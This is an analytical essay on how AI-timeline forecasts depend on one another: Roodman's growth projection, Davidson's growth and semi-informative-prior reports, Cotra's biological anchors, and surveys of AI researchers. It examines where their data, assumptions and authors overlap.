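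The circularity is easy to miss because the argument also works in reverse. If explosive growth were coming and only AI could cause it, we could infer that AI was coming too. That inference is valid, but it requires a reason to expect explosive growth that does not depend on AI. Roodman's curve provides one for anyone who still trusts it for the period after 1880, but Davidson's probability does not, because he calculated it from an assumed probability that AI will arrive.

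Davidson's own use of the result is not circular. He asked only whether economics rules out high probabilities of transformative AI, and he can use the one-third figure to help answer that without forecasting when AI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AI that can replace workers, then learns for certain that there will be no explosive growth this century. The 30% would fall to zero if such AI always caused explosive growth, but only to 22% if it does so one time in three, because AI without explosive growth remains possible. An economist's confidence in steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against AI than it first appears, unless the definition of AI includes explosive growth, as Cotra's does.

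### Several projections from one set of data

Other projections of long-run growth might seem to confirm Roodman's. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejects smooth acceleration. He divides history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. World output increased by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the period before. If that pattern continued, he suggests, a new period in which output doubles in a matter of days might begin within a century. He calls this a weak indication, and three periods provide only two transitions from which to estimate a third.

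Davidson's own projection, the growth multiplier model, adjusts Roodman's approach and gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth, fifty years later than Roodman's 2043. The date therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. Both projections rely on the same kind of historical series, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate findings that growth will explode this century.

Hanson's data overlap with Roodman's too. According to an earlier version of his paper, Hanson used a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long, with newer estimates of the prehistoric population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses De Long's series, and finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. De Long started from Maddison's figures for modern output. He estimated earlier incomes using the population growth rates in a 1993 paper by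 the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE onwards come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Roodman also used.

The population estimates have a similar history. Roodman says that they "are not independent", because authors have copied, adjusted or extended earlier figures. As a result, estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because copying would produce it whether or not the original figures were right.

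Roodman tested his result by replacing his output series with De Long's. When both series end in 2000, the switch moves the median date for infinite output from 2031 to 2022. This is a useful check on Roodman's income estimates, because De Long estimated income differently. But it does little to check the population figures, which both men took largely from the same atlas, and population accounts for most of the growth in output before 1800.

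Hanson's work projects an upswing this century without assuming smooth acceleration, so Roodman's similar result is not merely a product of that assumption. However, an error in the ancient figures would affect both projections, so Hanson's work cannot rule out that those figures are wrong.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that estimates of early population are mostly too unreliable to use. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had also commented on Roodman's paper, examined the claim that growth had been rising in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better datasets, including some from archaeology, were if anything slightly in tension with the claim.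 Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth would fit the evidence at least as well.

Maddison's income figures have critics as well. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes a 2009 review in which the economic historian Gregory Clark described the pre-1820 figures as fictions, "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the ...". Clark thought Maddison's medieval incomes were implausibly low given the wages of English labourers.

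Small errors matter because ancient growth was so slow. In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that correcting a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between the period before that date and the 1,500 years after it. Spread over 1,500 years, such an error changes the estimated annual growth rate by about 0.03 percentage points, which is about as large as the entire growth rate Davidson gives for an early stage of the acceleration (0.03% a year).

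Christiano still favours continuous acceleration because growth rose between 1500 and 1900, a period with better data, and because a single equation with random shocks needs fewer assumptions than several periods, each with its own growth rate. He adds that the doubtful figures for the years 1 to 1500 include one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, so discarding them weakens the case against it too.

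In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found. Any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate towards infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He also checked how errors in the ancient data would affect his projected date. Dividing the oldest values by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the median from 2047 to 2050, and multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. But these tests shift all the early values in the same direction, so they do not address Garfinkel's main doubt, whether growth before 1500 was accelerating at all.

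In the same comment, Roodman makes a larger concession, saying he finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in separate episodes and would put significant weight on all of them being in the past. But he notes that Hanson also saw growth as a series of episodes and still projected a dramatic change within a century. That argument works only if the episodes form a pattern. If the industrial revolution was a single event with causes of its own, it gives us little idea of when to expect another.

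Davidson concludes that the feedback loop probably played an important part in history but is not the whole explanation. He accepts that the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the dispute, and that the rise in growth from 1500 to 1900 could have been one slow transition. As evidence for the loop, he cites Kremer's comparison of five regions that had been isolated from one another. The regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. This comparison does not depend on total world output, but it does require historians to have ranked the ancient populations correctly. As evidence against the loop, Davidson notes that growth during the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicts.

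In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He says Roodman's projection would fail, but guesses that a replacement based on growth modes would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He also says the theoretical case that AI could cause explosive growth would survive, with somewhat less support. He is right about the theory, because the models that Davidson adapted from modern economics do not need any figures from before 1900. But those models predict explosive growth only if AI can replace workers, so dating that growth requires a forecast of AI. The projections that do not need such a forecast depend on the ancient figures.

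## What do biological anchors share with the growth evidence?

Cotra's forecast defines transformative AI in terms of economic growth. It also depends on the premise that AI able to do human work would make the economy grow about ten times faster, which Davidson's growth research was meant to test. Cotra limits what a developer can spend to a share of GDP, too. But her estimates of how much computation an AI would need come from neuroscience and machine learning and don't depend on economic history.

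### How Cotra reached her dates

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model that would transform the economy if people used copies of it everywhere. On AXRP, she described that date as a proxy for when TAI will arrive. That date could be too late, because several specialised systems might together have the same effect sooner. It could also be too early, because developers need data and suitable training environments as well as computation.

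Cotra measured computation in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. His central estimate counts each firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells, as one to ten FLOP. Cotra allowed ten times the brain's figure for an AI model, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. A camera, for example, is larger than an eye and costs more to make, but captures less detail.

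Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the amount with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in each second of work at human speed, and P is its number of adjustable values, or parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, which grows with the model's size. H is the "effective horizon length", the seconds of work that each example takes. A prediction of the next word in a sentence can be checked almost at once, but a research plan might take months to evaluate. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Lengthening it from one second to one year multiplies the computation required by about 30 million. Her median estimates therefore run from about 10^31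 to about 10^38 FLOP.

Three of her six anchors assume short, medium and long horizons. The others use the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she gave the six anchors 90% of the weight and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

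These estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends that would make the training affordable, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's figures. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, and the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040. If the computation required halves every three years, it falls 32-fold between 2025 and 2040. Over the same period, the amount of computation a dollar buys would grow 64-fold, and spending would grow 100-fold. Together, the three trends would let developers complete a training task about 200,000 times as demanding in 2040 as in 2025.

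The probability for a given year is the share of Cotra's distribution that lies below what a developer could afford in that year. She also ran the calculation with more cautious and less cautious inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critical review of Karnofsky's summary, collects the results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
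| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra presented the outer columns as views that someone could reasonably defend. A commenter on the review points out that they are not a confidence interval, so they do not give the probability that the true answer falls between them.

### What economic history cannot affect

Most of the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast concerns the computation requirement, and nothing in the growth evidence corresponds to it. Roodman's curve would be the same if Carlsmith had underestimated the brain's computation a thousandfold. If Maddison's medieval incomes are fictions, as Clark believes, that doesn't change the number of synapses in a brain or how training computation rises with model size.

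Forecasts based on the brain also have their own history. Cotra traces them to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who expected AGI at about the time a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which they tended to place between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early, because people would still have to find the right program to run on such a computer. Her main addition was to estimate how much computation it would take to find that program by training.

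In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her reasons for changing the hardware figures show that this part of the forecast depends little on growth data. A newer chip offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as her earlier reference chip. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. Multiplied together, these corrections make computation 6 to 14 times cheaper. She also became slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because technology companies' share prices had fallen sharply.

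Growth data from 2000 to 2019 delayed Roodman's median projection by 16 years, while the biological anchors forecast moved earlier for different reasons. Because the two forecasts respond to such different information, they are at least partly independent.

Biological anchors and the growth evidence overlap more in the people involved than in the data. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Christiano also defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel's criticism. Cotra states that her conclusions are her own and may not represent either man's views. But she said on AXRP that one loose focus of the work was checking whether there was a good case for Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036.

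### The limit on spending

Cotra assumed that developers could never spend more than 1% of the largest national economy's GDP on one training run. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She also assumed that the largest economy would grow at 3% a year, close to the American average of recent decades.

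American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the spending limit for that year would have been $210 billion. If GDP grows 3% a year, the limit passes $1 trillion in the early 2070s and reaches about $2.2 trillion in 2100. If spending doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would not reach the limit until about 2042. Before then, faster or slower economic growth would hardly affect the forecast.

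The effect is small even in later decades. If the American economy grew at 6% a year from 2020 to 2050, the limit in 2050 would be about 2.4 times what Cotra assumed. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would provide the same gain in less than two years if they kept improving at her initial rates. With no economic growth, the limit in 2100 would be about a tenth of what she assumed, a difference of one order of magnitude in a distribution that spans 22.

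Cotra's assumption of 3% growth conflicts with Roodman's curve, on which growth accelerates before 2043 whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Someone who cites both Cotra's dates and Roodman's is therefore relying on incompatible accounts of the economy in the 2030s. This is not double counting, since replacing 3% with Roodman's faster growth would make Cotra's dates slightly earlier. The assumption is consistent with Cotra's own conclusion, because it describes the years before a transformative model exists, and with Davidson's view that growth will accelerate again only once AI can replace workers.

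A less visible but possibly more important link is the supply of researchers. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would keep improving quickly for decades, which takes a lot of research. In the semi-endogenous models that Davidson favours, slowing population growth eventually limits the number of researchers, so chips may improve more slowly, as other technologies would. Davidson's 40% chance of economic stagnation would then count against Cotra's forecast too.

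The semiconductor and AI industries could avoid this problem for a long time by recruiting from other fields, so computing could keep improving even if the economy stagnated. But a slowdown in computing would have a large effect on the forecast. Hadshar reran Cotra's model with inputs from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Their forecasts implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that spending would double every 8.4 years. The rerun gave a median of about 2090, and those two changes account for most of the difference from Cotra's result.

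### A definition that needs a premise about growth

Cotra's formula gives the cost of training a model, but not the model's effect on the economy. She connected the two by imagining a virtual human, a program that could do anything a remote worker can, about as well, quickly and cheaply. On AXRP, she said she and her colleagues believed such a program would be transformative, meaning that if someone released it into today's world, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating.

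Davidson examined this belief when he considered what might hold growth back, and he was far from certain that it was true. If he had rejected it, Cotra would have had to redefine what her 80% referred to. His theoretical work is therefore better understood as a test of one step in her argument than as another forecast that agrees with hers.

If economists discovered that construction, mining and physical experiments would hold growth to 10% a year however capable AI became, there would be no explosive growth. By Cotra's definition, there would be no transformative AI either, even if companies used virtual humans everywhere. That discovery would refute both forecasts even if her estimates of the brain and of chip prices were accurate.

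A reader can avoid this dependence by treating the 80% as the probability of AI that can do most human work. Karnofsky does something similar when he applies Cotra's figures to PASTA, which he defines by its ability to automate science. The 80% is then no longer a forecast of tenfold growth. To get one, the reader has to multiply it by the probability that such growth follows, and Davidson's research is the main source for that probability.

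### Why 80% and 25% can both seem reasonable

Cotra's 80% for TAI by 2100 is more than three times Davidson's 25% for explosive growth, and her conservative 60% is more than twice as high. Davidson's slightly higher growth threshold explains very little of the gap. In Roodman's equation, an economy growing at 20% a year would reach 30% after output doubled about once more, in roughly three years. The difference in thresholds would matter only if growth settled between 20% and 30%.

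The delay between training the AI and faster growth explains slightly more. A model trained in 2095 has little time to change the growth rate before 2100. Cotra's probability rises by about 30 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, an average of 0.6 points a year. If growth took ten years to respond to the AI, the probability for 2100 would fall by about 6 points, to 74%.

Most of the remaining gap concerns whether capable AI would lead to explosive growth. If explosive growth requires such AI, then a 74% chance of the AI and a 25% chance of the growth imply about a 34% chance that the AI would lead to the growth. Davidson's figure for this step was more than one third, so the two forecasts can agree almost exactly. Raising his 25% to 30% would increase the implied chance to only 41%.

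This reconciliation works only if Cotra's 80% refers to AI that might or might not speed up growth, but she defines it as AI that would. Her wording does allow for AI that could drive growth but doesn't, for example because a government bans it, a war prevents companies from using it, or its developer keeps it secret. But to accept both figures under her definition, we would have to expect obstacles like these about two times in three. Davidson's main doubts are about what would happen after companies had put the AI to work, and a model that failed to raise growth for those reasons would not be transformative in Cotra's sense.

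Cotra and Davidson therefore disagree about the economic effect of human-level AI, which Cotra took as given and Davidson thought uncertain. They may also disagree about how likely such AI is, but we cannot infer Davidson's view of that from his 25% alone. He was right that economics gives no strong reason to dismiss Cotra's probabilities if they refer to AI that can do human work. But if we keep her definition and apply his one third to her 80%, the result could be as low as 27%.

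In the tournament, the same group answered both kinds of question. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound change. The median for "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, was 3.75%. The second figure is 29% of the first, close to the 31% ratio of Davidson's 25% to Cotra's 80%.

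Hadshar warns that the answers are not coherent. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance of happening by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. Still, incoherence alone is unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference between the AI question and the growth question.

Other forecasters have expected growth to follow AI almost immediately. In June 2022, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that one month would pass between the development of AGI and world output rising 25% above any previous year. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* cites this as support for Cotra's growth-based definition, but warns that the causation might run the other way. Forecasters disagree so much about the step from AI to growth that a definition treating it as settled makes the evidence for TAI look stronger than it is.

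### Dates or bounds

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra described her report's quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". Other people have since used her model and reached very different dates. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adjusts the inputs and reaches a median of 2036 for when enough computation becomes available, compared with about 2090 using the superforecasters' inputs. Both dates fall outside the range of 2043 to 2065 that Karnofsky took from Roodman, so the fact that Cotra's own median fell inside it is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

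Some early evidence suggested that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. Hadshar cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, based on historical data, that better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a task every nine months. Over ten years, that would reduce the requirement about 10,000-fold, while halving every three years would reduce it only tenfold. Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress than her sources reported, because they measured narrow tasks that researchers could directly optimise. Trends on such tasks might overstate progress towards a transformative model, but the gap is so large that her figure would look slow even after a substantial discount.

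The tournament forecast that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which had already proved too low by 2023. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate for the largest run as of 2023. A 2023 dialogue also called *AI Timelines* discussed a limit on chip supply. Developers could still train larger models by spending more on readily available chips, but within a few years further growth would require the semiconductor industry to expand faster. Cotra thought TAI was more likely to arrive after that than before. A limit set by the capacity of chip factories is more like one of Davidson's economic bottlenecks than the fixed share of GDP in Cotra's original model.

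Cotra's general approach has held up better than her specific numbers. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls her report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. It credits her with anticipating the AI boom and being right about scaling, the idea that AI becomes more capable as developers train larger models with more computation.

Karnofsky had already argued that readers should not rely on the exact dates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He explains his reasoning most clearly in an earlier summary, where he suggests stepping back from the details. In 2021, the largest models were less than 1% of the size of a human brain by Cotra's measure. If her trends roughly hold, developers will be able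 to afford some of her most demanding requirements before 2100. These include the evolution anchor, which he considers very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. We may not know how much computation TAI needs, but the amount developers could afford this century would cover most of the plausible range.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the inputs are too uncertain to give a date. It also relies less on economics, because the exact GDP limit matters little when the range is so wide. But the argument depends on hardware trends continuing until late in the century, and Cotra considered her hardware forecast "substantially more murky" after about 2040. It also bounds only the date when computation stops being the obstacle, and AI might not make the economy grow ten times faster even then. And Karnofsky's summary table lists the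 method's result, about 50% by 2055, under "Probability estimates" rather than as a bound.

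## What do semi-informative priors share with the other forecasts?

Cotra's forecast depends on how AI systems learn and what computation costs. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set out to forecast AGI without using either. The simplest version of his method counts only the years people have spent on AI, uses nothing from Cotra, and gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. But his published estimate of 8% also includes versions that count computation, and these use her price forecast and estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution.

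### From sunrises to AGI

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work. Davidson asks what probability the person should give to such AGI by 2036.

The simplest answer uses the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the sunrise puzzle. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assigns equal probability to every value of that chance. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if the trials had followed one success and one failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 was about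 20%.

Laplace's rule has an absurd starting point, though. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial and rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month.

Davidson therefore lets the user choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/X, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The more virtual successes the user chooses, the less each failure lowers that chance. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been. After n failures, with v virtual successes, the next trial has a 1/(X + n/v) chance of succeeding.

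With one virtual success, which is his usual choice, this becomes 1/(X + n). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, we multiply their separate chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

chance of no success in the next m trials = (X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. With n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI. With Davidson's central value of 300 for X, the chance of no AGI is 363/379, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI.

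The 4% is low mainly because the first-trial probability was low. The 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 needs a better reason than decades of failure. The other inputs matter less here. Using half a virtual success instead of one gives 3.6%, and starting in 2000 instead of 1956 gives 4.8%.

### Where does one in 300 come from?

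Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes, or groups of similar cases.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
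| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, which he tries to allow for in his conservative figure. He uses the technologies under development in 2020 to guard against excessive optimism. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and he expects fewer than one success every twenty years, the yearly chance for each must be low. The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts' data on how long mathematicians took to settle them.

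Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

It is also unclear what a first-trial probability means. A value of 1 in 300 implies that researchers had that chance of building AGI in their first year, though they would have had to make many discoveries one after another in that year. The chance should have been almost zero at first and risen later, but the formula makes it highest at the start.

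Davidson replies that we should judge the 1/300 figure by what it implies over a longer period. With one virtual success, it gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and a 50% chance within 299 years. If trials were monthly, the first-trial probability would be smaller, but the chance per century would be the same. We can also drop the idea of repeated trials and treat the formula as a statement about how much total effort AGI will take.

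He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance for the first century at about 25%, so these models gave a lower chance in the early years and a higher one later. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The increase is modest because the models include no information about how many achievements remain, and there might be only one.

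This reply gives the number a usable meaning, but it doesn't show that 25% per century is right. That still depends on which past projects resemble AGI, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years don't reflect how many people are working on AI. Davidson's second version instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years (years of work by one researcher) to date. He assumes this total grows by 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers. He compares that with 4.3%, the average annual growth in the effective number of American researchers across all fields from 1930 to 2014.

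At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With X = 300, the formula gives 8%, twice the calendar-year estimate. If typical fields grow at 8.6% instead, the estimate is 5.1%.

The third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. With falling prices and higher spending, many such increases should occur by 2036, and the central estimate rises to 15%.

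Davidson gives each version a starting weight of 30% and reserves the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights because nobody had built AGI by 2020. A version that had given that outcome a 50% chance would double its weight relative to one that had given it 25%. The combined probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low inputs give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and his high inputs give 18% and 35%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the central forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and does not reach 50% this century.

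### What the computation version takes from Cotra

For the computation version, Davidson had to estimate the chance that a 1% increase in computation would produce AGI. One of his methods derives this from the researcher version by assuming that one doubling of total research is equivalent to five doublings of computation. He based this ratio on an OpenAI study in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. This method gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

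His three other methods use biology to estimate how much computation AGI might need. The lifetime method assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years by Carlsmith's estimate. The evolution method assumes a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the nervous systems of all animals during evolution. It counts failures only from 10^21 FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computation, so it includes very few. The third method spreads most of the probability evenly across the factors of ten between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. Their estimates for 2036 are 12%, 18% and 22%, and averaging them with the 10% gives the 15%.

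The final combination leaves out the third method. Of the 30 percentage points of weight on computation, 15 go to evolution, 10 to the lifetime method and 5 to the comparison with research. Biological estimates therefore determine the first-trial probability for 25 of those points.

All the computation methods also need a forecast of the largest training run in 2036. Davidson took the price trend, in which computation becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036, from Cotra's draft report. He also credits her draft for his spending assumptions, although his central case is more cautious than hers. In his, the largest run costs $1 billion in 2036, a level she expected in 2025.

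The biological methods break Davidson's own rules about evidence, which exclude estimates of how much computation AGI needs. He admits that they depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report", but he kept them because their results were broadly similar to his others and so seemed to make the findings more robust. But all the computation methods use the same price forecast, so they would still partly agree even if that forecast were wrong.

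The forecast of computation prices affects the result more than the estimate of how much computation evolution used. With $1 billion of spending, the evolution method gives a probability of about 16% by 2036. That would fall only to about 14% if evolution had used a thousand times more computation than Cotra estimated, but to about 9% if the price of computation had stopped falling in 2020.

We can roughly estimate how much the borrowed material affects the combined estimate by keeping the 10% weight on AGI being impossible and dividing the rest equally among the remaining versions.

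| Versions included | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, researcher-years and computation | 8% | 20% |
| Calendar years and researcher-years | about 5% | about 16% |
| Calendar years only | about 4% | about 16% |

The overlap with Cotra therefore accounts for a large part of the 2036 estimate but only about a fifth of the 2100 estimate. A mistake in her price forecast would affect Davidson's combined figure, but her figure does not depend on his reference classes.

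Davidson's growth report cites both Cotra's forecast and this prior, so her price forecast lies behind both citations.

### What the prior takes from economic history

The third reference class, technologies that transformed work and society, draws on the same history as the growth evidence. Davidson assumes that two such transformations have occurred, presumably farming and the industrial revolution, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind, so these assumptions give an upper limit of 1/130 on its probability.

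His central value of 1/300 is well below that limit. Without this reference class, the check based on technologies under development would still keep the first-trial probability below 1/100. The class could matter to someone more optimistic, because a first-trial probability of 1/130 gives a 7.7% chance by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%.

This use of history lowers the probability of AGI, whereas Roodman's projection raises the probability of explosive growth. Lowering the probability this way quantifies the objection, which Karnofsky also discusses, that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. A reader who lowers the first-trial probability because transformations are rare, and then lowers the forecast again because economic growth has rarely changed so much, counts that rarity twice.

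Davidson uses economic data again when he tests very early start dates. One possible start is 5000 BCE, since people arguably wanted to automate their work by then. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to about 0.2%. But a year in the ancient world produced much less technological progress than a modern one, so he gives the early years less weight. He tries weighting years by world population, growth in world output and growth in French income per person. The period from 5000 BCE to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036. Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on his conclusions, since his central estimate starts counting in 1956 or later.

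The researcher version has a theoretical link to the growth evidence. Davidson justifies counting percentage increases with a model by Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on the technology they already have:

rate of technological progress = δ × L × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. If φ is less than 1, this is a semi-endogenous model like those in his growth report, and each 1% increase in total research raises technology by a constant percentage. He also assumes that every 1% rise in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. If economists rejected this account of research, both his explanation of modern growth and his reason for defining a trial this way would be weaker. The calendar-year version does not depend on the model.

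Even that version is not completely separate from the other work. Karnofsky, Cotra, Roodman and Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, all commented on the report. Davidson focused on 2036 partly to compare his result with Karnofsky's earlier estimate of at least 10%, and he sometimes checked his inputs by asking whether the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable. He also cites Grace's survey as evidence that most experts consider AGI possible, but doesn't use the dates they predicted. These connections could have moved his results closer to his colleagues' views, but not enough to produce agreement, since his 20% for 2100 is far below Cotra's 80%.

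### A starting point for other evidence

A prior is the probability someone holds before considering further evidence. In the railway example, the prior was the town's 20%, which the engineer's prediction raised to 50%. Averaging the two to get 35% would be a mistake, because the 50% already incorporates the prior.

Davidson intends his result to work the same way. In an appendix on updating, he lists evidence that should move it. The gap between current AI systems and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years. Expert surveys and Cotra's report should raise the probability for the coming decades, by more or less depending on how much the reader trusts them. Economic evidence could lower or raise the probability, depending on whether the reader gives more weight to steady modern growth or to the long-run acceleration.

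The first item can have a large effect. If a reader is sure that nobody will build AGI before the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. This is a normal use of the prior, which leaves out what AI systems can do and therefore gives too much probability to the years immediately ahead.

Davidson's 20% for 2100 is compatible with Cotra's 80%, because a reader can start from the first figure and reach the second if the evidence about brains, training and prices is strong enough. That evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 16 to move the odds from 1:4 to 4:1. A reader who thinks it is much weaker should end up below Cotra's figure.

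In practice the distinction is harder to maintain, because Cotra and the survey respondents published complete forecasts rather than likelihood ratios. Davidson advises readers to move "towards" those forecasts, which can look much like taking a weighted average. How far to move depends on what the other forecasters have already considered. If an expert has fully allowed for how long ambitious research projects take, the prior adds no information to the expert's forecast, and averaging the two would count the same caution twice. Cotra's formula doesn't explicitly allow for this, so the prior can still be a reason to lower her figure.

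Readers also risk counting Cotra's evidence twice. Davidson's 8% for 2036 already includes her price trend and her estimate for evolution, so a reader who starts there and then updates on her report uses both again. If her report deserved a likelihood ratio of 4 for AGI by 2036, that reader would reach 26%, while a reader who started from the calendar-year figure of 4% would reach 14%. The choice of starting point matters less for 2100, where the same ratio would raise 20% to 50% and the calendar-year figure of 16% to 43%.

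## Are expert surveys and outside reviewers a separate check?

Cotra, Davidson and Roodman were colleagues at Open Philanthropy, so agreement from outsiders would be stronger evidence than more agreement from within. Karnofsky's case relies on two groups of outsiders, the AI researchers who answered a survey and the experts who reviewed the reports. The survey is older than the reports, so its respondents could not have copied them. But the dates the respondents gave differed by decades depending on how the question was worded, and a survey of economists, which is not in Karnofsky's table, is evidence against his case.

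### Four surveys of AI researchers

Karnofsky's source for the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports the first of four rounds run by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. In 2016, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth, responded. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions word for word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the October 2023 round, which widened the pool from two venues to six.

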